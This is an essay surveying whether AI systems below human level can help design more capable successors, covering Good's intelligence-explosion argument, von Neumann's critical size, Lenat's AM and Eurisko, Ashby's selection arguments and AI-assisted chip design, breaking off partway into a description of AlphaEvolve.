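# Whether machines of less than human intelligence can help design their successors

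## What is being asked

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improvement to an artificial intelligence (AI) system increases the capacity to make the next one. Writers on AI have discussed it since the 1960s, usually as something that would begin once machines had surpassed people. It is less clear whether it could begin earlier. A machine may do useful work without being able to improve its own design. The question is whether such machines can still help build their successors, meaning the next, more capable systems, whether people or machines design them.

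If machines below human level cannot help design their successors, people might live alongside useful but limited machines for generations, until somebody finds a way past the limit. If such machines can help, they help bring that period to an end, and its length depends on how much they contribute.

For most of its history, the subject was far from anything engineers could build. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, thinks this changed only recently, with systems that can program, do mathematics and research, and work coherently for long stretches well enough to make recursive self-improvement seem plausible.

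### Good's argument

Discussions tend to start from one paragraph by Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The reasoning, with its steps spelled out, is short:

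1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, and so on. Good named the result an "intelligence explosion".

The first three steps are hard to fault because they are a definition, a truism and a conclusion that follows from the two. (One might quibble that Good compared the machine with any one man, although nobody designs a modern AI system alone.) The problem is step 4, in which Good said the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky (2013) observes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have questioned this since.

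In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) works out what step 4 needs. He writes δ for the margin by which the first machine more intelligent than any human exceeds its own creator in intelligence. For the explosion to happen, that machine must be able to create another that exceeds it by at least δ, and the same must hold for each machine after that. This assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis". The thesis could be false. If a gain of 10% in one generation yields a gain of only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began, however many generations follow. Intelligence and design skill might also not be closely related, in which case a more intelligent machine need not be a better designer.

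Good argues that if there is an ultraintelligent machine, there will be an intelligence explosion. This makes superhuman ability sufficient for an explosion but leaves open whether it is necessary. People sometimes read the paragraph as though it settled both, but it doesn't show that only superhuman machines can help design their successors.

Chalmers wrote that the path to superintelligence "need not start at the human level". A system far below human level overall could set off the same mechanism if it could design something significantly more intelligent than itself, which could do the same in turn. The sequence would eventually pass the human level. He was cautious about whether any such system would exist, and he thought humans were the clearest case of a designer able to amplify intelligence in this way. His examples below the human level were the "Gödel machine", a theoretical self-improving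 program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that nobody had built at the time, and biological evolution, which he considered an indirect example at best.

The argument is loose in another way, which matters more for weak machines. Good's definition requires superiority at *every* intellectual activity, but step 3 uses only machine design. A machine that surpassed everyone at designing machines but wrote poor poetry would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, yet this would not affect whether step 4 holds. Chalmers rebuilds the argument without a general notion of intelligence. His version requires only some capacity G such that a gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems with G. Programming ability is one of his candidates. Other abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning, would then grow along with G to the extent that they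 correlate with it.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good allowed that machines might get no further than being "fantastically useful", though he bet against it. In 1965 he argued that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers and Yudkowsky both omit this condition when they quote the argument. *Good 1964*, on the blog flyingpenguin, has the full paragraph.

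### Contributing, designing alone, and improving repeatedly

"Helping to design a successor" can mean at least three things, and arguments about it go wrong when they slide from one to another.

A machine *contributes* when its work makes the successor arrive sooner or turn out better than it would have with people alone. For example, an engineer designs next year's laptop on this year's laptop, which simulates the circuits and checks the layout. The old laptop isn't very intelligent, but its work makes the new one better.

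*Designing a successor alone* is a much taller order. Think of a customer and a tailor. The customer explains what the suit is for and how much money there is, then comes back to collect it. A machine in the tailor's position would receive a goal and a budget of computing power and return a finished, tested AI system, having chosen for itself which ideas to try and which results to believe. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of how much that involves. It uses a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. A machine that could handle five of the six would contribute enormously and would still not be designing anything alone. In September 2026, by OpenAI's account, people still set the company's research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue,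 and high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what its AI agents wrote. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor as it goes.)

*Improving repeatedly*, as used here, requires gains that help produce further gains. A child who learns to read a little better can manage harder books, which improve the child's reading further. A cook who sharpens the same knife every Sunday also makes repeated improvements, but they don't meet this condition because no sharpening makes the next one go any better. Wen (2026) makes the same distinction in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, where repeated optimisation counts as recursive improvement only if the gains strengthen the capacity to produce later gains.

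Either of the last two kinds of involvement can occur without the other. A machine might design a successor entirely alone, but the process would stop there if the successor were better at chemistry and no better at designing machines. The process could also be recursive without any machine working alone, if people in a laboratory used each generation of machines to build the next and each generation helped more than the one before.

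The term "recursive self-improvement" needs some care because its definitions differ. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies it to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. That definition excludes a machine that needs a person for one step in ten, as well as weaker machines. Conitzer describes one AI system designing and creating a better one, which creates a better one still, but doesn't specify how much people may help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the term more broadly, as a process in which gains in one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure can produce these gains together, without any program rewriting its own code. The paper uses the term *autonomous* recursive self-improvement for the case where AI systems do much of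 the work with little human direction.

The broad definition is the right one for a question about weak machines because it leaves the question open. It does make the word "self" rather odd. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what precisely the "self" is supposed to be, and under the broad definition it is a whole research enterprise, including the people. The broad definition also covers partial cases. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, suggest one that is plausibly happening already, in which AI systems create or select better training data for the next generation of models.

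### Less than human at what?

A sub-human-level machine falls short of a competent human in general ability, though it may exceed humans at particular tasks. The second half of that definition covers a very wide range of machines, including pocket calculators. In his 1965 paper, excerpted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good already credited machines with greater speed and accuracy in routine calculation and humans with greater imagination.

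The AI systems of 2026 fit the definition in a stranger way, because they can do some difficult programming work but fail at simpler tasks. Genewein and colleagues report that these systems have found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them, and have translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. But *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites an international safety report's finding that leading systems still fail at some forms of counting and spatial reasoning. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to figures in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), though this result depends as much on their hands and motors as on their intelligence, and designing a better machine doesn't require household skills.

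Researchers call this kind of profile "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar, so the gaps in a system's abilities are hard to see from outside. Different systems also seem to have much the same gaps. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight kinds of ability for six systems from Google and OpenAI, and finds substantially larger differences between abilities than between systems. If that holds more widely, replacing one company's model with another's won't fill many of the gaps.

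"Less than human" can mean below human level on average or below it in the few skills that design needs. A machine could beat the best engineers at programming, mathematics and running experiments but be hopeless at most other things, such as cooking, driving and comforting people. It would be well below human level on average, but it might still be able to design its successor. Another machine could be better than people at nearly everything except telling a promising experiment from a pointless one. Its average would be superhuman, but left to itself it might use a huge amount of computing power and produce nothing of value. An overall score would rank the second machine above the first, even though the first may be better at designing a successor.

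Real systems look more like the second machine than the first, at least within AI research. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI system and asks them to make it run faster. By April 2026 its best model was making the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But Anthropic also reports large gaps when Claude has to choose the goals. Similarly, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to invent new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

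Machines seem to lack some technical skills as well as judgement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Writing that code is ordinary, if difficult, software engineering.

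### Three positions

People hold roughly three views on this question. The first is that a machine below some threshold of intelligence cannot improve its own design. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) is a recent example, in which self-improvement depends on a capacity for self-reference. The second is that weaker machines contribute from the start, with each generation helping to produce the next one sooner. The third is that self-improvement depends on whether better machines speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress, and not on any particular level of intelligence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) takes this view.

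These views can be compatible. Someone can believe that weak machines help from the start and that their help compounds only once the feedback is strong enough. Someone can also believe that a machine needs a certain level of ability to design a successor alone, but that machines below that level can still do useful work. It would be a much stronger claim that machines below some level of ability can't contribute at all.

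## The case for a threshold of ability

Machines below an ability threshold might translate, calculate and search libraries better than any person, but they could not improve their own design. They would remain only as capable as their designers had made them until people built something better.

### Good's threshold and Good's ceiling

Good (1951) first looked for the threshold in programming. His review of D. R. Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines* suggested that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being a superior "if the machine could do its own programming". This was a natural threshold because programmers at the time had to spell out every step, so a machine could do only what somebody had already worked out how to do. A machine that wrote its own programs would not have this limit.

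By 1962 Good had proposed a longer route. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a much larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. In this account the lizard machine does not help build the baby machine, and machines join the design work only at the level of Newton.

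Good also described what would happen if he was wrong and machine intelligence had a low ceiling. The machines would have an immense memory but "only a modicum of intelligence". They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of it would be uninspired by the standards of gifted people. The main hope of explosive progress would then lie with specially bred human geniuses, who might find a way past the ceiling. Good thought it "odds on" that the ceiling did not exist. He came closest to giving a reason for one in an endnote, where he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would run into insurmountable problems of organisation, as countries and businesses can. He preferred other explanations of why people aren't cleverer, such as that a bigger head would make them top-heavy.

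This ceiling seems odd, because Good expected the limited machines to transform scientific research, and designing a better machine is partly scientific research. It is hard to see how they could transform the rest of science without also helping to design better machines.

### Von Neumann's critical size

A better reason to expect a threshold comes from lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in December 1949, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He discussed machines that build other machines, and a quality he called "complication", which meant roughly how difficult and involved a machine's tasks can be.

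Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while larger ones can build equals or betters, in a process that can become "explosive". A threshold would explain why machine tools seem more complicated than anything they make, yet living things have produced more elaborate descendants for as long as there has been life. Each generation of machines might be expected to be simpler than the last, because a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it as well as rules for putting it together. Von Neumann guessed that for machines made of one or two dozen kinds of simple part, the critical size would be in the millions of parts.

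He supported this with a design for a machine that loses nothing in reproduction. It floats among spare parts and has three components:

- A builds any machine from a coded description of it.
- B copies descriptions.
- C runs B and then A, attaches a copy of the description to the new machine and sets it loose.

If the description is of A, B and C themselves, they build a second complete machine with its own description, and that machine can do the same. The combination can reproduce even though none of its components can do so alone. One can also add any other device D to the machine and its description. A random error in the part that describes A, B or C will usually make the offspring sterile, but an error in the part that describes D produces a changed D, which later generations inherit. Some of these changes might be improvements.

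So complication need not decline from one generation to the next. But von Neumann did not derive the critical size, and he admitted that the idea would stay vague until somebody defined complication properly. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later made part of it exact by defining a "generation rank" for things that generate others of their kind. It proves that in most cases the rank falls irreversibly from parent to offspring, and that a threshold of rank exists.

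Von Neumann's "critical size" is a threshold of organisation, not intelligence, and quite a stupid machine could be above it. His own machine has no intelligence to speak of. It follows a tape, and any improvement comes from a copying error that happens to turn out well. It also works alone, with no engineers to help. His argument does show, however, that the ability to make something better than oneself could appear fairly suddenly instead of growing smoothly from nothing.

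### Animals, failed programs and bias

In *Self-improving AI* (2007), J. Storrs Hall asked whether learning has a critical level. He used "universality" for a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. This requires more than the ability to build a machine as intelligent as oneself. People might one day build a machine exactly as intelligent as themselves, which could build another, without any of them being able to build a more intelligent one.

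Many AI researchers thought no such level existed, and called the belief in it the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall gives three arguments for their view.

One argument for a threshold comes from animals. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, and cats house-train their kittens, but the concepts they can form are clearly limited. Chimpanzees will never create a chimp-level AI, however long they try. People may have a similar limit, only a little higher. They learn a great deal in childhood and then settle into a fairly fixed understanding of the world, with no sign of runaway self-improvement.

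Another argument for a threshold is based on inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Every learner needs one, since endlessly many patterns fit any set of examples. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, while a weak one leaves the learner general but, on this argument, hopeless at large problems. So any useful learner must be limited in what it can learn.

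The remaining argument is from experience. Self-improvement was on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, and by 2007 half a century of attempts had failed. Some programs learned from experience, but only within an area fixed in advance, while general programs gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them in. Research on programs that write programs had been a strong subfield until about 1980 but had then largely disappeared. People most often cited the failures of two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, because these had come closest to succeeding.

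### AM and Eurisko

*AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) describes AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. AM started with 115 basic concepts, including sets and lists, each stored as a form with slots for details such as definitions, examples and generalisations. It used more than two hundred rules of thumb, or heuristics, to propose ways of filling the slots and creating new concepts. It added each proposal to a list of tasks, together with the reasons for it, and always worked on the task with the best reasons.

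AM's discovery of numbers shows how this worked. AM looked for examples of equal sets and found very few. One of its heuristics was to loosen any concept with very few examples, and one of the looser versions of equality was "has the same length as". Another rule then replaced all lists of the same length with a single standard list, which represented a whole number. From there AM reached multiplication, divisors and primes, the numbers with exactly two divisors. In a couple of hours it defined about three hundred concepts, half of them well known to mathematicians, and it conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorisation.

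AM then made fewer and fewer useful discoveries, because it could invent concepts but not heuristics. When it moved from sets to number theory, it needed new heuristics but had only those suited to sets. Fixing this by treating heuristics as one more subject for the program to explore turned out to be much harder than Lenat expected. Lenat and Brown explain why in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, as does Lenat in *EURISKO*. AM made small changes to short pieces of code in the programming language LISP, which is so close to mathematics that a small change to the definition of one useful concept often gives another. But a heuristic was a large piece of LISP code, and small changes to it almost always gave a useless rule or worse.

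Eurisko, Lenat's next program, therefore had a new language for heuristics, which spread each one across dozens of slots. Heuristics were now concepts like any other, so heuristics could work on heuristics. The program became famous for its success at a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, and the program fought simulated battles and adjusted its designs. For example, it lowered its rating of energy guns after dozens of simulations in which enough armour made a ship immune to them. Its fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and a new fleet won in 1982.

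Eurisko could also change its own control code, the part that decided what to do next. Lenat had written that code in an editable form for this purpose. The changes "always resulted in bugs", which he attributed partly to an inadequate mastery of programming. Eurisko is the clearest early example of what believers in an ability threshold have in mind, since it could beat every human player at designing fleets but could not improve its own control code.

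It's less clear that the obstacle was a lack of intelligence. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, rebuilt parts of both programs and found a different fault. A discovery program keeps going only if it can build further concepts from its new ones. AM's rule for making standard lists recognised only a few simple relations between lists, which Lenat had fixed in advance, and its results had no structure that the rule could work on again. The rule fired once, produced the numbers and never fired again. Even then, Lenat had to look at the lists of identical tokens and name them "Numbers". Haase's remedy was a better way of storing concepts, an engineering change that doesn't obviously make a program more intelligent.

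### Why learning might have no limit

Hall did not accept the bootstrap fallacy. He thought the case for it generalised from brains and programs below the critical level, which would fail whether or not that level existed. Some of his arguments against it are suggestive at best. One uses a theoretical method of prediction by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, which can find any regularity in any data. No computer can run it exactly, but there seems to be no barrier to better and better approximations. Another is that evolution searches and builds much as AM did, so by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. It did not stall, and whatever kept it going might work in software.

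Hall's argument from human uniqueness supports a threshold more directly. Humans and chimpanzees have almost the same genes, but there are only about as many chimpanzees in the world as people in Green Bay, Wisconsin, while humans live everywhere. Neanderthals had larger brains than modern humans, but their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. Hall thinks such a large difference in results must come from a difference in kind, and that a general ability to learn without limit would explain it.

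The argument he found most compelling comes from science. Memory and lifespan limit what any one scientist can learn, but there seems to be no limit on what science as a whole can learn. A machine at human level could presumably run as a whole community of scientists, so universality is possible.

Hall doubted that every human-level machine would be capable enough. He suggested that the average human mind might be just below universality. He estimated that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and that roughly 1% of people become scientists or engineers. He asked whether a machine with an IQ of 100 might only get a lot of work done, however fast it ran, while a fast machine with an IQ of 140 or 200 would start exponential self-improvement. If computers kept improving at their usual rate, a human-level program would run a thousand times as fast after ten years on hardware of the same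 cost. It could take a college course in ten minutes. But if it thought like an average person, it would produce a thousand times as many average ideas and might never have the one it needed.

This is a conjecture, which Hall posed as a question. He took the figure of 140 from a web page of IQ scores and noted that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. People also disagree about how far speed can substitute for intelligence. The computer scientist Toby Walsh has argued that speed alone doesn't make anything more intelligent, an argument known as the fast-thinking dog. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess.

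Hall also concluded that unlimited self-improvement needs a community of machines, each at the level of a research scientist. A single mind can get stuck in its ways however fast it runs, whereas a community contains people with different biases, and sooner or later somebody's bias fits the problem. Hall's community would include mavericks like Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against the orthodoxy of geology. Even then, self-improvement might start slowly. In *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, Hall imagines an AI equivalent to a thousand very bright people. He estimated that about a thousand top people were already working on the core questions of AI, so this machine would improve itself about as fast as the field was already improving.

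The argument from science and the requirement about scientists do not fit together well. If every scientist is limited and science isn't, then limited minds can achieve together what none of them could alone. Nothing in that argument shows that each member must have an IQ of 140, or even be human-level. (Whether many weak researchers can make up for a few strong ones is a separate and harder question.)

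### How much intelligence is the minimum?

Nobody has measured the minimum intelligence needed for recursive self-improvement. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) guesses that it is about human level, though he follows Chalmers in not ruling out something lower. It might also be higher, since human programmers have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence.

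One argument for a threshold is what Yampolskiy calls the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. A system complex enough to improve itself may be more complex than it can understand. A squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain, and a cleverer animal has a more complicated brain to understand. But designers may not need this kind of understanding. AI researchers build language models, the systems behind chatbots, without knowing in detail how they work.

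Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible at any level. Suppose that a program cannot solve problems of difficulty X. If it rewrites itself and then solves one, the rewriting was part of its way of solving the problem, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning would show that a child who can't yet read could never learn to. The mistake is that "cannot" means "cannot as it stands" at the start of the proof and "cannot even after changing itself" at the end.

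Yampolskiy traces the idea that the threshold lies at human level to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a person following rules, with unlimited time and paper, can compute exactly what an idealised computer can. This would make people universal, but an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory is universal in the same sense, so the thesis cannot put people above the threshold and today's machines below it. Hall deliberately distinguished his own notion of universality from this one.

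Yampolskiy still thought that weaker machines could contribute. Teams of people and machines had done very well at chess and theorem proving, and he wrote that it would be surprising if they had no advantage in designing AI. He called this "indirect" recursive improvement. The minimum ability he was looking for applies to a machine that makes all the changes itself.

### The introspection threshold

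Zhang, Yuan and Zhang present the most mathematical version of the case in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (July 2026). They argue that von Neumann's threshold has a counterpart for self-improving AI, and that a system needs introspection to cross it. They define introspection as the capacity to simulate one's own operation.

Their starting point is Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation from 1938. Take any procedure f that turns the text of one program into the text of another and always finishes. The theorem guarantees that there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does:

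φ_e ≃ φ_f(e)

Here φ_e is the function that program e computes. In effect, a program can obtain its own source code and compute with it. The simplest example is a quine, a program that prints its own source code.

Zhang and colleagues choose an f with three stages. It simulates a program for at most T steps, scores the result and then rewrites the program in the light of the score. The theorem then supplies a program that does all this to itself and outputs a successor, which can do the same in turn. They prove three main things about such programs:

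1. A program of this form can turn itself into any other program whatever through a finite series of rewrites.
2. Any finite, self-contained program that can deliberately rewrite all of itself must contain a description of its whole body and a means of reading it.
3. No general method can tell whether a given rewrite is an improvement.

The threshold is a conjecture that goes beyond these theorems. It holds that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it has this introspective structure. The paper reviews experiments on language models and finds only "quasi-introspection", a patchy and unreliable self-knowledge. In one study, for instance, models predicted their own settings no better than they predicted another model's. There is also no established evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine what a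 model does.

The theorems are about structure and don't set any level of intelligence. One of the paper's constructions is a program that has the required structure but uses no judgement. It replaces part of itself with every possible string of symbols in turn, shortest first, and accepts every change. A program that can become any other program also won't necessarily become a better one, and Zhang and colleagues say their results do not guarantee improvement.

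A more serious limitation is that the second theorem assumes a self-contained program that rewrites itself completely, and building a successor requires neither. A machine in a laboratory could edit the code that trains models, start a training run and test the result without simulating itself. People design AI systems without a description of their own brains. Introspection is necessary at most for a system isolated from everyone and everything else, and nobody develops AI that way.

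### Programming came early

Hall predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because programs that write programs were among the least developed parts of AI. He also quoted a colleague's explanation that understanding what a customer wants from a program requires arbitrary knowledge of the real world.

Language models became strong programmers early, while they still failed at simpler tasks. The colleague may well have been right about the need for worldly knowledge, since these models learn from enormous amounts of text about nearly everything. Hall did not foresee that a machine could have so much of this knowledge and still fall short of people in other ways.

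The mistake matters because his reassurance partly depended on it. If the first human-level machines had been secretaries and drivers, machines would have done ordinary jobs for a time while people still did AI research. Instead, machines were working on AI software while they were still poor at many ordinary jobs.

Good's 1951 remark also holds up poorly, because machines now write programs without being generally superior to people. One could defend it by saying that he meant the machine's *own* programming, which in 1951 covered everything a machine could do. But a language model's abilities are mostly in its weights, and skill at writing code is not enough to predict which training run will produce better ones. That takes research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments to pursue and which results to trust. If a machine must reach some threshold of ability to design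 a successor alone, that threshold is now more likely to be in research taste than in programming.

Part of Hall's argument from experience still holds. The decline of automatic programming no longer counts as evidence, and present models don't share Eurisko's poor grasp of programming. But the gains from self-improvement still tend to diminish. Zhang and colleagues cite a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, with gains that level off after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, revision often makes a model's reasoning worse. Even agents that rewrite their own code still depend on tests that people have devised.

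The argument from inductive bias has held up worst. Essentially one method, training on huge amounts of text and then on feedback, has produced systems that program, translate and do mathematics. Its inductive bias is weak by the standards of 2007, but the method still works on large problems when given enough data and computing power.

The argument from animals is right that a creature can learn a great deal without ever being able to design a mind. But it ranks ability on a single scale, with design near the top, and treats anything lower as no help at all. A chimpanzee can't do any part of an AI researcher's job, but a language model can do many parts and fail at others, which a single scale can't describe.

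His contrast between IQ 100 and IQ 140 may still hold, especially if read as a contrast in research taste. A very fast researcher with poor taste would mostly finish pointless experiments sooner.

Hall's requirement of a community has held up best, and it makes the task harder for machines working alone. A model is easy to copy a thousand times, but the copies all have the same biases, and Hall wanted a community because its members' biases differ. Models from different companies may not add much variety either, if their gaps are as alike as the comparison of six Google and OpenAI systems suggested. Human colleagues do add variety, so a laboratory where people and machines work together already has the mixture of minds Hall thought necessary, and he gives no reason why its machines must first reach the level of a research scientist.

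## The case that weaker machines contribute from the start

People and machines already design AI systems together, and the work consists of many steps. On the second view, a machine contributes as soon as it does some of those steps better or more cheaply than a person would. It can be very bad at the rest, because people still do them.

The claim that weaker machines can help design stronger ones needs defending, though it can sound obvious, because many people feel that a designer can't make something cleverer than itself. If they are right, a weak machine can never help much in designing a stronger successor.

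### Ashby's chess player

In his 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?*, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cyberneticist, asked whether a machine can contain more design than its designer put into it. The classic argument from design for the existence of God assumes that it can't. *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter that introduces and reprints Ashby's work, summarises his answer. If the designer builds the machine to learn from its own experience, information from the environment adds to the original design, so the machine's true designer is the person and the environment together.

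A later paper, *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), explains how this could work. Ashby thought that people admire geniuses for the wrong thing, because new ideas are easy to produce and the hard part is picking out the right ones. A kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube will produce any number of new ideas, and a child who doodles symbols for long enough will eventually write down a true equation, along with a huge number of false ones. So a problem-solving machine needs only a source of random variation and a device that rejects everything except a solution.

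Ashby rejected the objection that the device can select only what its builder made it select. He compared it to a medieval engineer's belief that no machine could amplify a man's power, since no machine gives out more work than goes in. Yet one stoker with a shovel can keep a whole factory running, because his small effort puts coal in the furnace and the coal supplies the main power.

Selection can also work in two stages. Suppose someone needs a plumber and knows of two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green from the two takes one bit of selection. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which takes 15.6 bits. They have selected the same number, but the secretary has done far more of the selecting. In the same way, a designer can choose a test and leave the machine to find something that passes it. In chess the test is winning, and a person who plays badly can still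 tell who won.

Ashby had built a small machine of this kind, the homeostat. It had four boxes of components, each with a needle, and the boxes acted on one another. Whenever the needles strayed from the centre, the machine drew new settings from a table of random numbers until the needles came back. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings without knowing which would work.

Evolution is the same process on a far larger scale. Copying errors produce variation, survival selects among the variants, and the results include the human brain. Since nothing in the process is intelligent, a designer doesn't strictly need intelligence to produce something intelligent, let alone more intelligence than its product.

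Evolution took more than three billion years. Ashby knew that speed was the weak point of his argument, and spent half of the 1956 paper on it. A problem with a thousand parts, each with a hundred possible settings, has 10^2000 combinations, and no computer will ever try them all. But if a machine can test each part separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one per second.

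Ashby listed other shortcuts. One can search a model instead of the real thing, as Leverrier and Adams did when they located Neptune with pencil and paper in a few months. Past experience rules out whole regions of the search space. It also helps if small changes have small effects, because the searcher can then tell when it is getting closer. The heuristics in Lenat's AM lacked this property. In the ideal case, where every test eliminates half of the remaining possibilities, twenty tests are enough to find one answer in a million.

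Ashby concluded only that the method might work. His argument shows that a machine can surpass its designer, but not that it will do so within anybody's lifetime. That depends on the problem, especially on whether there is a quick and reliable test for a good answer.

Hall worries that speeding up an average mind would only yield more average ideas. He is probably right if it takes months of work to tell a good idea from a bad one. But if a quick test is available, a thousand mediocre ideas can be very valuable, because somebody can keep the best one and discard the rest.

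### Laying out chips

Chip design has several tests of this kind that are easy to run, and AI depends on chips. A chip takes years to design, so its designers have to guess what AI models will need when it is finished. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Google's attempt to shorten one of the slowest stages, in which engineers decide where on the chip each component goes.

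The system, later named AlphaChip, treats this as a board game. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries a layout, receives a score and adjusts. The board is a grid laid over the chip. AlphaChip places the large blocks, such as memory, on the grid one at a time, and a conventional program then arranges the small components around them. The score combines the length of the wiring, how tightly the components are packed and how congested the wiring is. These stand in for what the engineers want, a fast, small chip that uses little power, because speed, size and power use take much longer to measure.

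AlphaChip positioned the components of a chip, but people had designed those components and decided what the chip would do. People also supplied the goal, the scoring rule and the search space, meaning the grid and the permitted moves.

Google says that AlphaChip, its system for laying out computer chips, got better with practice. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the system trains on blocks from earlier generations of the TPU, Google's own AI chip, before it lays out new ones. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) describes a test in which a version without this practice needed 48 hours to approach what a trained one produced in six. It also reports that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of TPU, 15 in another and 25 in Trillium. According to company figures in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*,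 the wiring was 3.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts in the first of those generations and 6.2% shorter in Trillium.

Other researchers dispute that AlphaChip works well. Goldie and her co-authors were replying to critics who, they said, had skipped pre-training, used too little computing power and stopped training too early. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), since revised to answer these complaints, reports new tests by the critics. They used Google's pre-trained version, trained it for twice the suggested number of rounds and added more modern test chips. Human experts still did better than AlphaChip, and so did simulated annealing, which used far fewer computers. This old method makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements and accepts worse layouts less and less often as it runs.

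Outsiders cannot easily settle this because Google has not released everything needed to repeat the original results. Google had little reason to put inferior layouts in chips on which it spends billions, and Goldie and colleagues say that the TPU team took a long time to trust the system. But nobody has shown the advantage on public test cases, and a 6% reduction in wire length does not mean a 6% improvement in AI. Who is right matters less for the present question than one might expect. If the critics are right, simulated annealing lays out chips better than Google's more intelligent system, even though it is about as unintelligent as a useful program can be and very close to Ashby's random variation with selection.

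Machines have since taken on much more of the work. In September 2026, Roach reported in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that OpenAI had used AI to help design its Jalapeño chip and had developed it in half the typical time. A start-up called Architect Labs went further with Redwood, a small AI chip. 凤凰网's report on it, *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), calls Redwood the world's first chip designed entirely by AI in its title. By the company's account in that report, two human architects wrote the specification, and an AI system designed and verified the chip in under two weeks. The company also says that the system can rebuild and recheck most of the design within 48 hours of a change to the specification, and that AI models running on Redwood then found ways to speed up the chip.

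Redwood so far runs only on a reprogrammable chip that imitates it. The reported figure of 3.4 times the performance per watt of a small Nvidia processor is a projection. People still wrote the specification, though they now supply a description of what they want rather than the nearly complete design they once had to provide.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is closer to Ashby's scheme than AlphaChip, and its contribution to its own successors is easier to trace. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it as a system that evolves computer programs. It works in a loop:

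1. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version of it.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from its database and shows them to a language model.
3. The model proposes a change to the code.
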